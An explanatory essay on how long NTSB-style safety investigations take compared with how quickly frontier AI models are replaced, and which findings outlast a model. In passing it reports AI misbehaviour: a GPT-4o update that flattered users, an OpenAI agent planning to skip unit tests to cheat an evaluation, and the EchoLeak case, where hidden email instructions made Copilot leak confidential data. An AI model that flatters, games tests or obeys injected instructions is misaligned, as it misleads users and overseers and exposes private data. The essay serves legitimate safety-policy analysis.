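# Investigation timescales and the release pace of frontier AI models

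## How long safety investigations take and how soon AI models are replaced

A safety board is a public body that investigates accidents to prevent them from happening again, and leaves legal blame to courts and regulators. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships, railways, pipelines and, since 2022, commercial spaceflight, as well as some road crashes. Such a board typically takes one to two years to explain a serious accident. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a report that takes two years still reaches people who fly and maintain the same type. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have much shorter lives because their developers release successors every few months.

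The United States has no safety board for AI. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the accounts that followed came from companies and private research groups. If a government set up a board that used the NTSB's methods and worked at its pace, the board's first final report would probably describe a model that the developer had already replaced several times. How much that matters is disputed, and the dispute depends on how long a board needs to investigate and how long a model lasts before it is replaced.

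### What a safety board does

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation. Congress moved it out in 1974 because the department also regulates transport, and an accident may expose a failure of the regulator. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency could do the job unless it was "totally separate and independent" of the others. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the Board's five members, and a staff of just over 400 carries out the investigations.

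The Board can issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony, but it cannot write regulations or punish anyone. Its main tool is the safety recommendation, a request to a regulator, company or trade body to change something specific. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

The NTSB's most complete publication on an investigation is the final report, which contains findings, recommendations and a statement of "probable cause". Before that, its specialists' factual reports go into a public docket, and in urgent cases the Board can publish an early recommendation. Most final reports are modest. Of the 1,436 completed in 2025, office directors signed 1,418 under delegated authority, the great majority on aviation accidents, and the Board's members adopted the other 18. A serious AI failure would presumably belong with the 18,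 but the averages below mostly reflect the smaller cases.

The Board's statements of probable cause carry no penalty, though they can sound like blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Engineers and mechanics have more reason to talk to a body that cannot fine or sue them. The arrangement also lets investigators look beyond the person who made the last mistake. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and a search for a culprit might have ended with the workers who left them out. The Board also asked why Boeing's records, training and inspections had let the aircraft leave the factory without the bolts. It traced the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that ineffective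 enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, had contributed.

### How a major investigation runs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, divides an NTSB investigation into four phases: launch, fact-finding, analysis and report production. The NTSB investigated the collision on the evening of 29 January 2025 between an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard.

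Site work takes days or weeks. A "go team" usually leaves within hours of the first notice. On roads and railways, investigators have to hurry because the authorities want to clear the wreckage and let traffic through. For a major highway crash, the team has an investigator-in-charge and five specialists, who cover the vehicle, the road, human performance, survival and the motor carrier. In Washington, salvage crews had raised the helicopter from the Potomac River by 6 February.

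The NTSB does not employ enough engineers to know every aircraft type in detail, so it uses a party system, in which manufacturers, operators and government agencies join the investigation as "parties" and send technical staff. An NTSB specialist, the group chairman, leads each technical group on a subject such as engineering, flight operations or human performance, and writes its factual report for the docket. The system has an obvious weakness, since Boeing's engineers help investigate Boeing's aircraft. To limit the effect of such conflicts of interest, the NTSB has its own chairmen write the analysis behind the draft report, and the party agreement allows only the NTSB to release investigative information.

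All the investigating offices share one Office of Research and Engineering, which has 49 positions. In 2025 its staff completed 529 readouts of flight recorders and other devices, 210 reports on broken or worn materials, 203 medical reports, and 61 reconstructions and animations of how vehicles moved.

Most cases never have a hearing. For the Washington collision, the Board heard 33 hours of sworn testimony over three days, from 30 July to 1 August 2025, six months after the accident.

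NTSB staff turn the analysis into a draft, which goes through a long series of internal reviews before the board members vote on it in public. According to *An Unofficial Transcript of the Jan. 27, 2026 NTSB Board Meeting Presentations*, that meeting was the first time members and staff had met to discuss the draft. The members adopted it two days before the anniversary of the accident, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations, a total that WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) quotes from the chair, Jennifer Homendy.

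So the hearing fell at the halfway point, and the remaining work was largely analysis, writing and review. The most detailed account of why the writing takes so long is now twenty years old. It is testimony that Gerald Dillingham, a GAO director, gave to a Senate subcommittee, published as *National Transportation Safety Board* (Dillingham, 2006). His auditors interviewed investigators and editors and drew on a study by the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton. They found that a new accident takes people off existing investigations. One manager said that a single sudden launch to an accident would delay all his unfinished reports by two months. The directors of the highway and the rail and pipeline offices said they could not open more than two investigations at a time.

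A draft then went for review to the investigating office, the engineers, the lawyers, the recommendations staff, the executive secretariat, the managing director and each Board member, often more than once. Booz Allen counted an average of 28 separate reviews, usually held one after another. If each took a week, to use an illustrative figure, together they would take more than six months. The agency had one person for final layout and typesetting, and about ten reports that the Board had already approved were waiting to be published.

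Eleven of the investigators and six of the writer-editors told the auditors that review often made the recommendations clearer, though many also thought there was too much of it. A senior official defended the many levels of review, saying that each office had contributed to the work and should see the result. He also said that the NTSB sometimes ran the reviews in parallel to save time, but it had no criteria for when to do so.

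It is hard to tell how far this still describes the NTSB, partly because the agency has never had good figures on staff time. The RAND Corporation advised it in 2000 to track the staff hours spent on each investigation. GAO was still asking for a working system in 2023 and still listed that recommendation as open in 2026, though the NTSB had sent it new documentation in March. Nobody outside the agency can therefore say how much of a 20-month investigation is spent waiting.

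By law, the NTSB must tell Congress each year which investigations have overrun and why. Its list for 2025 has 16 that had passed 12 months. The NTSB attributes 11 of the delays to "prioritization of resources" alone, four to technical complexity, and one to both. If those labels are accurate, most of the late investigations were late because staff were busy with other work, and a board with more staff could have finished them sooner without changing its method.

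That shortage persists even though the NTSB leaves many accidents uninvestigated. The law requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident and every fatal railway accident. Yet between fiscal years 2017 and 2021 it reported 8,958 accidents that it should have investigated but did not, almost all of them on the railways. In its 2025 list of such cases, the reason it usually gives is "limited resources". The NTSB can choose which highway crashes to investigate, and officials told GAO that they consider, among other things, whether a crash raises national issues and whether it involves an emerging technology.

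### How long it takes

Dillingham told the senators that the NTSB "routinely" took longer than two years to complete major investigations. The average for major aviation cases had risen from about 1.25 years in 1996 to almost 3.5 years in 2006. Some of those cases were exceptional (the explosion of TWA flight 800 took over four years to resolve), but the trend was clear. Booz Allen's average for major cases in all modes of transport was lower. Dillingham's text gives it as "1.8 months" or "1.9 months" for four of the five years, which cannot be right given the other figures. The consultants must have meant years, which makes the lower figure 21.6 months.

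According to NTSB figures in GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2023), the average investigation took 18.7 months in 2016 and 21.6 months in 2020. The 2020 average is the same as the one from fourteen years earlier, but this is partly coincidence, because the later figure covers all investigations and the earlier one only major ones. In early 2020, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NTSB working to speed up accident investigations* put fatal-accident reports at about 22 months, against an NTSB target of 12 to 18. Caseloads had been falling at the time.

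Homendy told Government Executive (2023) that the number of NTSB investigative reports more than two years old had fallen from a peak of 442 in early 2022 to near zero, and by September the agency claimed zero. Trains' *NTSB increases staffing, cuts time to complete investigations* (2023) and Railway Age's *NTSB Boosts Staffing, Reduces Average Investigation-Completion Time* both linked the change to record hiring. Trains reported that the agency expected to have 433 employees by the end of the fiscal year.

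Clearing 442 overdue cases in under two years is a real achievement, but it concerns only the oldest cases in the queue. An agency could have no overdue cases and still take 23 months to complete every investigation.

At the end of 2025, the NTSB still had two aviation investigations open from 2023, into a hard landing in Georgia in September and a bird strike in Louisiana in December. It planned to report on both in February 2026. Neither is on its list of 16 overrunning cases, which includes only investigations that staff have already submitted to the Board. The NTSB's annual report lists ten open aviation investigations into events from before 2025, while the overrun list has two. Anyone who relied on the overrun list alone would badly underestimate the delay.

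Recent cases give a better sense of the range. The dates below come from the annual report and NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and the month counts are the differences between those dates.

| Accident | Date | Final report or Board vote | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midair collision, Washington | 29 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 12 |
| Charter helicopter crash, California | 9 February 2024 | 6 May 2025 | 15 |
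| Door plug, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 | 5 January 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 18 |
| Container ship *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge | 26 March 2024 | 18 November 2025 | 20 |
| Turbulence injuries, Delta flight 175 | 29 August 2023 | 19 June 2025 | 22 |
| Air show collision, Dallas | 12 November 2022 | 4 December 2024 | 25 |
| Air ambulance crash, Nevada | 24 February 2023 | 4 June 2025 | 27 |

The budget request summarises eight aviation reports that reached a probable cause between October 2024 and September 2025. The investigations took 15 to 27 months, with a median of about 21. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative because the NTSB chose which reports to summarise, but it gives no sign that serious cases now move much faster than in 2020.

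The Washington collision, the deadliest accident in the table, is the exception. It had Congress's close attention, and the Board finished the investigation in 363 days. I would guess that some of the cases waiting on "prioritization of resources" waited behind it, although the NTSB does not say which work displaced which. Under present arrangements, a full investigation of this kind probably can't be done in much less than twelve months, and a board would have trouble finishing more than a few at once that quickly.

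NTSB staffing does not suggest that investigations will get faster. The agency had 438 full-time employees in 2003, 396 in 2006 and 397 in 2019. Staffing reached 445 in fiscal 2024, then fell to 416 by the end of September 2025 because of departures and a federal hiring freeze. The fiscal 2027 budget request would fund 445 again. In its *FY 2025 - FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025), the agency acknowledges that doing more work with fewer resources strains its ability to finish investigations on time.

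After the vote, somebody still has to act on the recommendations. In 2006, 305 of the NTSB's 852 open recommendations had been open for five years or more. Six months after the Board adopted its report on the Washington collision, Homendy complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps the Board had identified.

### How soon developers replace their models

In September 2025 the NTSB published recommendations about cracks in the landing gear of the Cessna 210 and 210B, light aircraft that Cessna introduced around 1960. Enough of them were still flying more than sixty years later to make the recommendations worthwhile, whereas no AI model has a comparable service life.

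One measure of turnover is how often the leading model changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines each model's scores on many tests of ability into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the model at the top of the index changed 17 times. The median leader stayed there for about seven weeks, and the average was similar, at roughly 50 days.

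This measure has limits. A model that loses first place does not go out of use as a result, and a bank that runs its customer service on one company's model may not care that a rival's model now ranks higher. The lead can also change because of a small difference in score. The release interval, the time between one model and its successor from the same developer, matters more to an investigator.

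OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days later. It released versions 5.1 to 5.6 in between, making seven steps that averaged 56 days each. GPT-5.3 first appeared as a specialised coding model, and if it is excluded the average is about 65 days. The version numbers don't measure how much changed at each step, and some releases may be more like their predecessors than one would expect from a new number.

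### Superseded, retired and deleted

"Replaced" can mean several things, each with different consequences for an investigator. A model is superseded when a better one exists, retired when users can no longer reach it, and deleted when its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) no longer exist.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had superseded it with GPT-5.6 by the summer. GPT-5.5 is due to leave ChatGPT in October, after about six months, which is half the time the NTSB needed for the quickest case in the table. OpenAI is keeping it in its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Neither the release of GPT-5.6 nor the removal from ChatGPT deletes GPT-5.5's weights.

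A superseded model poses little difficulty for investigators because it still runs and anyone can test it. Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer repeat the failure themselves and have to ask the developer to do it for them or to restore access. After a partial retirement like that of GPT-5.5, investigators could put the same questions to the model through the API, but a failure that depended on the instructions, tools and settings ChatGPT adds might not reappear. After a model is deleted, nobody can rerun it, and investigators have to rely on whatever logs and test results survive.

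Some aviation evidence is perishable too. The Board identified the loss of the cockpit voice recording from the Alaska Airlines flight as one of the safety issues in that case. But investigators still had the aircraft, with a hole in its side, and could examine it for as long as they needed.

### A failure on 7 August 2025

If GPT-5 had failed and caused an incident on the day it was released, 7 August 2025, and a board had investigated it as quickly as the NTSB investigated the Washington collision, the final report would have appeared twelve months later, on 7 August 2026. Epoch's 2026 table of record-holders lists 11 models that set a new high on the index between those dates, though its tables differ slightly between editions, so a recount could change that number a little. OpenAI alone had released six more versions by then, and GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days later.

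If the investigation took 21.6 months, the NTSB's average in 2020, the report would arrive in late May 2027. Past rates give only a rough estimate of how many models will have held the lead by then. If the lead keeps changing every seven weeks, the number will be about 13. At the rate of the twelve months just counted, it would be about 20.

By the same arithmetic, a board would have to finish within about seven weeks of a model taking the lead to publish its final report while that model was still the best available, and even then it would succeed in only half of all cases. At a week each, the 28 internal reviews that Booz Allen counted would take four times as long.

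## The view that reports will arrive too late to matter

If a final report takes one to two years and a model holds the lead for about seven weeks, a government could reasonably ask why it should pay for the report. Findings can lose their value in three ways. The model they describe may no longer be in use. The evidence behind them (the logs, the weights, the settings under which the developer ran the model) may have been lost, in which case investigators cannot establish much however long they take. Or the people who needed the findings, such as a company planning a release or a legislature drafting a law, may already have made their decisions.

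The strongest version of the view holds that all of this usually happens before a board could report, and that the money should go to something faster. Most of the writers whose arguments it draws on do not reach that conclusion, and some of them want a stronger board.

### The model, the evidence and the decision

The same problem arose earlier in cybersecurity. In 2021 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, inspired mainly by the NTSB, to investigate serious failures of digital systems. Trey Herr, who leads cyber policy research at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told a Senate committee that investigations of air crashes "can take years" and that the cyber board's field was "changing much more rapidly and unexpectedly" than transport (Herr 2024, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*). He still wanted Congress to give the board subpoena powers and to expand its full-time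 staff beyond five.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) apply similar reasoning to academic tests of language models. They write that the big developers "will likely have released newer models" between a paper's experiments and its first citations.

Evidence can disappear while a model is still on sale. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, warn that a developer may change a commercial model's weights without telling anyone, send requests to a different model, or alter the original model's behaviour through undisclosed further training. An investigator who tested the model a month after a failure might be testing something else under the same name. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note problems with logs as well: a company using a model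 may not be able to see everything its users put into it, AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough to trace what happened, and storing user data raises privacy concerns. An evidence hold, a duty to preserve such material until investigators finish, would meet much of this objection if imposed quickly enough.

The clearest example of a decision that did not wait for a report also comes from cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board's first report, in 2022, dealt with a serious flaw in the open-source software Log4j that left a very large number of systems open to attack. Federal agencies later proposed that their contractors keep an inventory of the components in their software, much as the board had recommended. But the agencies mainly cited a presidential order of May 2021, which predated the report. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* concludes that recent action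 on software security "might well have stemmed from" the incidents themselves more than from the board's work. This brief from DFRLab, which is part of the Atlantic Council, repeats much of Herr's testimony, so the two sources amount to one opinion.

The presidential order that created the board also asked it to examine the SolarWinds breach, which had prompted the order, but the board never did. The White House had written much of its response to SolarWinds before the board existed.

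At least one report arrived in time to matter. In August 2023 the Cyber Safety Review Board reported on Lapsus$, a criminal group, and recommended action against SIM-swapping, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. Three months later the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against it, and its chair credited the board. SIM-swapping was an old scam that was still going on, so the commission still had a decision to make when the report came out.

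### What Uber changed before the NTSB reported

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo driving itself with Uber's experimental software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB adopted its final report 20 months later, on 19 November 2019.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone.

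Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber resumed road tests with a different system on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash and eleven months before the report.

| | At the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Object whose label changes | Software discards its past positions | Software keeps them |
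| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Software assigns no goal | Software can assign the goal of crossing the road |
| Emergency braking | One-second delay, then full braking only if it would prevent the crash | No delay, and full braking even if it would only soften the crash |
| Volvo's own collision braking | Off while the car drives itself | On |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

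Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of its software. Uber said the newer version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Nobody outside Uber appears to have repeated the simulation, but the Board agreed that switching Volvo's braking back on had reduced the risk. The Board published its explanation of the software involved in the crash 20 months after that software had been taken off the road.

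This case strongly supports the view on the software, but it is weaker on the other two counts. The evidence survived because Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of recordings, from which they could reconstruct the last ten seconds to a tenth of a second. Uber also knew about some of the investigation's findings when it made its changes, because NTSB staff met its representatives during the inquiry and told them about safety problems they had found. Uber also ran an internal review and commissioned an outside one, and Fortune (2019) credits the changes to the reviews and the NTSB's findings together. The published record does not show how much each contributed. An investigation can evidently change a company's behaviour well before it produces a report, so the publication date is a poor measure of when the findings took effect.

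Some decisions were also still open in November 2019. FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* reports that the NTSB praised Uber for starting its overhaul early but still recommended a formal safety management system for its tests. By then, the federal road safety regulator had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, none of which gave it a way to evaluate them. The NTSB wrote to the regulator's acting head about the need for risk-management requirements for tests on public roads, an issue that Uber's repairs to its own cars had not settled.

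### How far research lags behind the models it tests

Medical research on language models offers a much larger sample than one crash, and the comparison is useful because a clinical trial takes about as long as an NTSB investigation and its subject changes just as quickly. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 papers that the medical database PubMed had indexed between January 2023 and June 2026. For the 5,775 papers that usably named the models they tested, they measured the time from the release of the newest model to publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026. Among the original studies, randomised trials, the most rigorous design, had the longest delays, with a median of 21 months, compared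 with three months for preprints, which authors post before peer review.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers' choice of model, not to the slowness of trials, though those figures seem to support the too-late view. They found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, the trials were no further behind than the other papers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers could close the gap by choosing newer models.

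I don't think their data support quite so strong a conclusion. The crucial comparison includes only 22 trials. The measure also seems to date a model family by its recent releases, since papers naming GPT-4, first released in March 2023, have a median lag of one quarter. A two-year trial of the original GPT-4 could therefore look almost as current as a preprint on last month's version. When they assumed instead that every study had used the earliest release in its family, the lag grew about twice as fast.

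Even if they are right, a safety board cannot adopt their remedy. They suggest that trials commit to the newest model available at registration, or treat the model as a replaceable part, but accident investigators have to study the model that failed.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, reviewed 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 35 had tested at least one model that had been superseded by a newer public version in the same family, though not necessarily retired. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old (395 days in journal articles, 56 in preprints). Only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the sample by hand for variety and coded it alone, so 35 out of 40 is not an estimate for the whole field, though the true share is unlikely to be small.

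Retirement before publication is much rarer. Wolfrath and colleagues used a language model to extract model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers, then looked up when developers had withdrawn each model or planned to. Of 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, 2.9% concerned a model that users could no longer access on the day of publication. Including models due to be withdrawn within two years of publication raises the share to 42%. Most of these papers therefore come out while readers can still check them, but often for no more than two years.

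A board would finish its work near the end of that window. OpenAI is due to withdraw the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. A board that began investigating GPT-5 on the day of its release would have published four months before the withdrawal at the speed of the Washington collision inquiry, but more than five months after it at the NTSB's 2020 average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also available for about sixteen months, and a third of the 172 papers that tested it appeared after it was withdrawn. Some models stay available far longer. OpenAI is due to withdraw GPT-4 in October 2026, after three and a half years.

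Some of the lag in published research arises because researchers test models that are already behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compared the models tested with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In principle this gap excludes publication delay, but only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave a test date. They estimated the other dates, so the gap may include some publication delay. For the 746 scored papers with a stated date, the gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose the models they did.

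### What could take the place of a board

Anyone who gave up on a board would still need some way to catch and correct failures. The obvious candidates are testing before release, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a regulator with the power to act, all of which can work faster than a board. Sidhu and colleagues discuss testing, monitoring and mandatory reports to regulators, but as complements to incident analysis. The main objection to dropping that analysis is that these substitutes cope badly with failures nobody expected.

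That reply is strongest against testing. Sidhu and colleagues write that assessment before release covers "anticipated failure modes under controlled settings", while real use brings new behaviour, deliberate attacks and uses the developer never imagined. Uber's experience suggests that even long testing in realistic conditions can miss a failure that somebody in the company could have predicted. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Its instructors trained operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones, but the software's design did not account for jaywalkers.

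Monitoring does better, because people can notice a problem they didn't predict. Developers already run automatic filters on their models' inputs and outputs, and search stored logs for what the filters missed. But Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that some harms are spread so thinly across users that the provider may never see them. Somebody also has to review what the monitors collect. Uber's cars carried cameras that filmed the operators, and in the eleven months to February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash before the crash happened.

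A regulator is best placed to respond to unexpected failures, since it can halt a system without knowing why it failed. Arizona did so in eight days. Some AI laws now require early notice that would make this possible. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days, or one day if people are in imminent danger. The weak point is that lawmakers have to define an incident in advance. The EU's definition covers only harm that has already happened, not near misses. California's counts a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures somebody, although the law does cover some deceptive behaviour by models before any harm occurs. The regulator might never hear about a new kind of failure that fits none of these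 descriptions.

After a halt, somebody also has to find the cause before it is clear when it is safe to start again. The best argument for the too-late view is probably that the developer can do this itself, since it has the model, the logs and the engineers, and can start the same day. Uber had what it considered a repaired system within nine months. Herr objects that organisations investigating themselves have financial, legal and reputational reasons "to mitigate fault finding, or at least its public reporting". Uber could find and fix its braking software without much embarrassment. But the NTSB also found that Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing contributed to the crash, and Uber would have had little reason to publish that because it needed the state's permission to test there.

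## The view that findings outlast the model

The argument that findings outlast the model is that much of a good report concerns the conditions around the failure, which usually change more slowly than the machine that failed. Uber replaced the software that failed in Tempe, for example, but Arizona's oversight of testing would have been just as weak for another company's cars.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to separate immediate causes from underlying ones. It sorts the causes of an accident into four levels, from lowest to highest: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation. In the Alaska Airlines case, the missing bolts belong at the lowest level and Boeing's failure to train and oversee its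 factory workers near the top. That failure affected every aircraft that left the factory, not only the one with missing bolts.

### Four levels of cause in an AI failure

An AI failure can have causes at four levels too: the model version, the training method and data, the environment where the developer tests the model or customers use it, and the developer's staffing, incentives and decisions.

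GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, illustrates the difference between a version and its training. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". An investigator could probably establish that within days, but the finding would apply only to that version and would matter for as long as people could use it. OpenAI withdrew the version in less than a week. Recent OpenAI models that were not withdrawn early have lasted about six months in ChatGPT and up to sixteen months in the API.

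OpenAI suspected that the cause was several changes to training, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research on how feedback can have this effect. Users may prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, and training on their approval then teaches the model to agree. That finding still applied when OpenAI released the update more than a year later.

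Findings about the environment vary more in how long they last. In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot pass confidential data to an attacker without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, so the finding about it soon became outdated. But EchoLeak was an example of a general weakness that researchers had described in 2023, in which an assistant that reads text from strangers may obey instructions hidden in it. A new model may resist such instructions better, but it will still read strangers' emails. Faulty tests can also outlast a model. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, the small checks that its code was supposed to pass. Its successors could try the same trick until somebody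 repaired the evaluation.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is probably the best example involving a developer's own decisions. In May 2025 it began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot, to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Restoring the old prompt would stop the responses, but a board would also want to know who could change a live product's instructions and who had to check the change. If one employee could do it alone, the next version of Grok would be vulnerable to the same kind of change.

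| Level | Example of a finding | Rough lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flatters users | Days if the developer withdraws the version, as OpenAI did here, otherwise 6 to 16 months |
| Training method and data | Training on users' approval rewards flattery | 1 to 3 years |
| Test or deployment environment | An assistant can obey instructions hidden in an email | Weeks for a single flaw, 2 years or more for the weakness behind it |
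| Developer's staffing, incentives and decisions | One employee can change a live chatbot's instructions unchecked (hypothetical) | 2 to 5 years |

Nobody appears to have measured these lifetimes. The figures are estimates from a handful of cases, and the one for the developer is the least certain. If they are roughly right, a report that takes 12 to 22 months would usually be too late for a finding about a model version but in time for most findings about the environment or the developer. Findings about training could be in time or too late.

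### A recommendation from 2008

Some transport safety findings have lasted much longer. One concerns ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and US rules already require it around busy airports. ADS-B In receives the broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic near them, but it is not yet standard. The NTSB dates its position on ADS-B In to 2008, but according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, Homendy said in January 2026 that the Board had recommended requiring it 17 times since 2006. By either date, the recommendation has lasted at least 18 years.

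It has lasted because it rests on the limits of human eyesight and reaction time. Without the receiver, pilots depend on "see and avoid". Within seconds, a pilot has to spot the other aircraft, recognise that the two are on a collision course, choose a response and move the controls, and the aircraft has to respond. Since 2008 the NTSB has investigated 211 mid-air collisions and near misses, about a dozen a year. After a mid-air collision at Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the Board recommended in 2021 that the FAA require both parts of the system. It asked for ADS-B In again after the Washington collision of January 2025, this time for every aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is compulsory.

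Congress was still arguing about it in late 2026. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act by unanimous consent on 17 December 2025. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* quotes Homendy's testimony that the Washington collision would not have happened if the bill had been law. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*.

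The NTSB had opposed the House bill as drafted in February. According to WTOP, that version would have asked the FAA to draft a rule on locator technology instead of simply requiring ADS-B In. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. On 17 November Senator Ted Cruz, the ROTOR Act's sponsor, announced that the two chambers had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In receivers in crowded airspace, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The next day Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that the military provisions were still under negotiation.

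Findings can evidently stay true for a very long time, but this one did so partly because nobody with the power to act on it had done so, which reflects poorly on the report that contained it. The gap also stayed open because the same aircraft kept flying without the receivers, whereas AI has no comparable ageing systems that stay in use for so long.

The NTSB's finding about the FAA is a better guide to AI. It attributed the Washington collision partly to the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes and the data it had, and to act on earlier recommendations. A regulator can have those faults whatever aircraft are flying, and an AI regulator could have them too.

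### Tempe, four years later

The wider findings from the Tempe crash remained useful after the equipment had been replaced. Carl Macrae published a study of the public reports on the crash in 2022, more than three years after Uber had resumed testing with a different system. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the study identified 24 sources of risk for developers to consider in later systems, grouped as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural. Four of these five categories concern something other than the technology.

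This is evidence that a researcher found the material useful, but not that any developer changed course because of it. Richards and colleagues also explain why such studies are rare. Macrae could work at that depth because the crash was a transport accident and official investigators had published detailed reports. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, and say that most have no such reports. Since the database's editors began tagging company responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had a company response. Journalists can often describe what a system did, but they seldom have access to records showing how a company approved it. Without a board, much of the longer-lived material may never become public.

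### What AI investigators would look for

A board would also have to ask the right questions, and researchers have started to list them. The fullest list, by Ezell and colleagues, has 46 factors that can contribute to an incident involving an AI agent. Seventeen are what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking relevant information or misreading a user's intentions. The term refers to observable flaws in an agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that it thinks as people do. Thirteen factors concern training data, feedback and learning methods. The other 16 concern the agent's surroundings: its tools, accessible information, task definition, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to everything else).

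Sidhu and colleagues' template for incident reports has a much shorter list, with eight contributing factors and a box for "unknown". Sorting both lists by the four levels takes some judgement, since a "system issue" in the template might mean several things, but the result is roughly as follows.

| Level | Ezell and colleagues (46 factors) | Sidhu and colleagues (8 factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 17 | 1 |
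| Training method and data | 13 | 1 |
| Test or deployment environment | 16 | 4 |
| Developer's staffing, incentives and decisions | 0 | 2 |

On this count, 37% of the factors in the longer list and one in eight in the shorter one are tied to a single model. If findings about training also expire with the model it produced, the shares rise to 65% and one in four. The counts weight all factors equally, however common or serious, so they describe what investigators would look for rather than what they would find.

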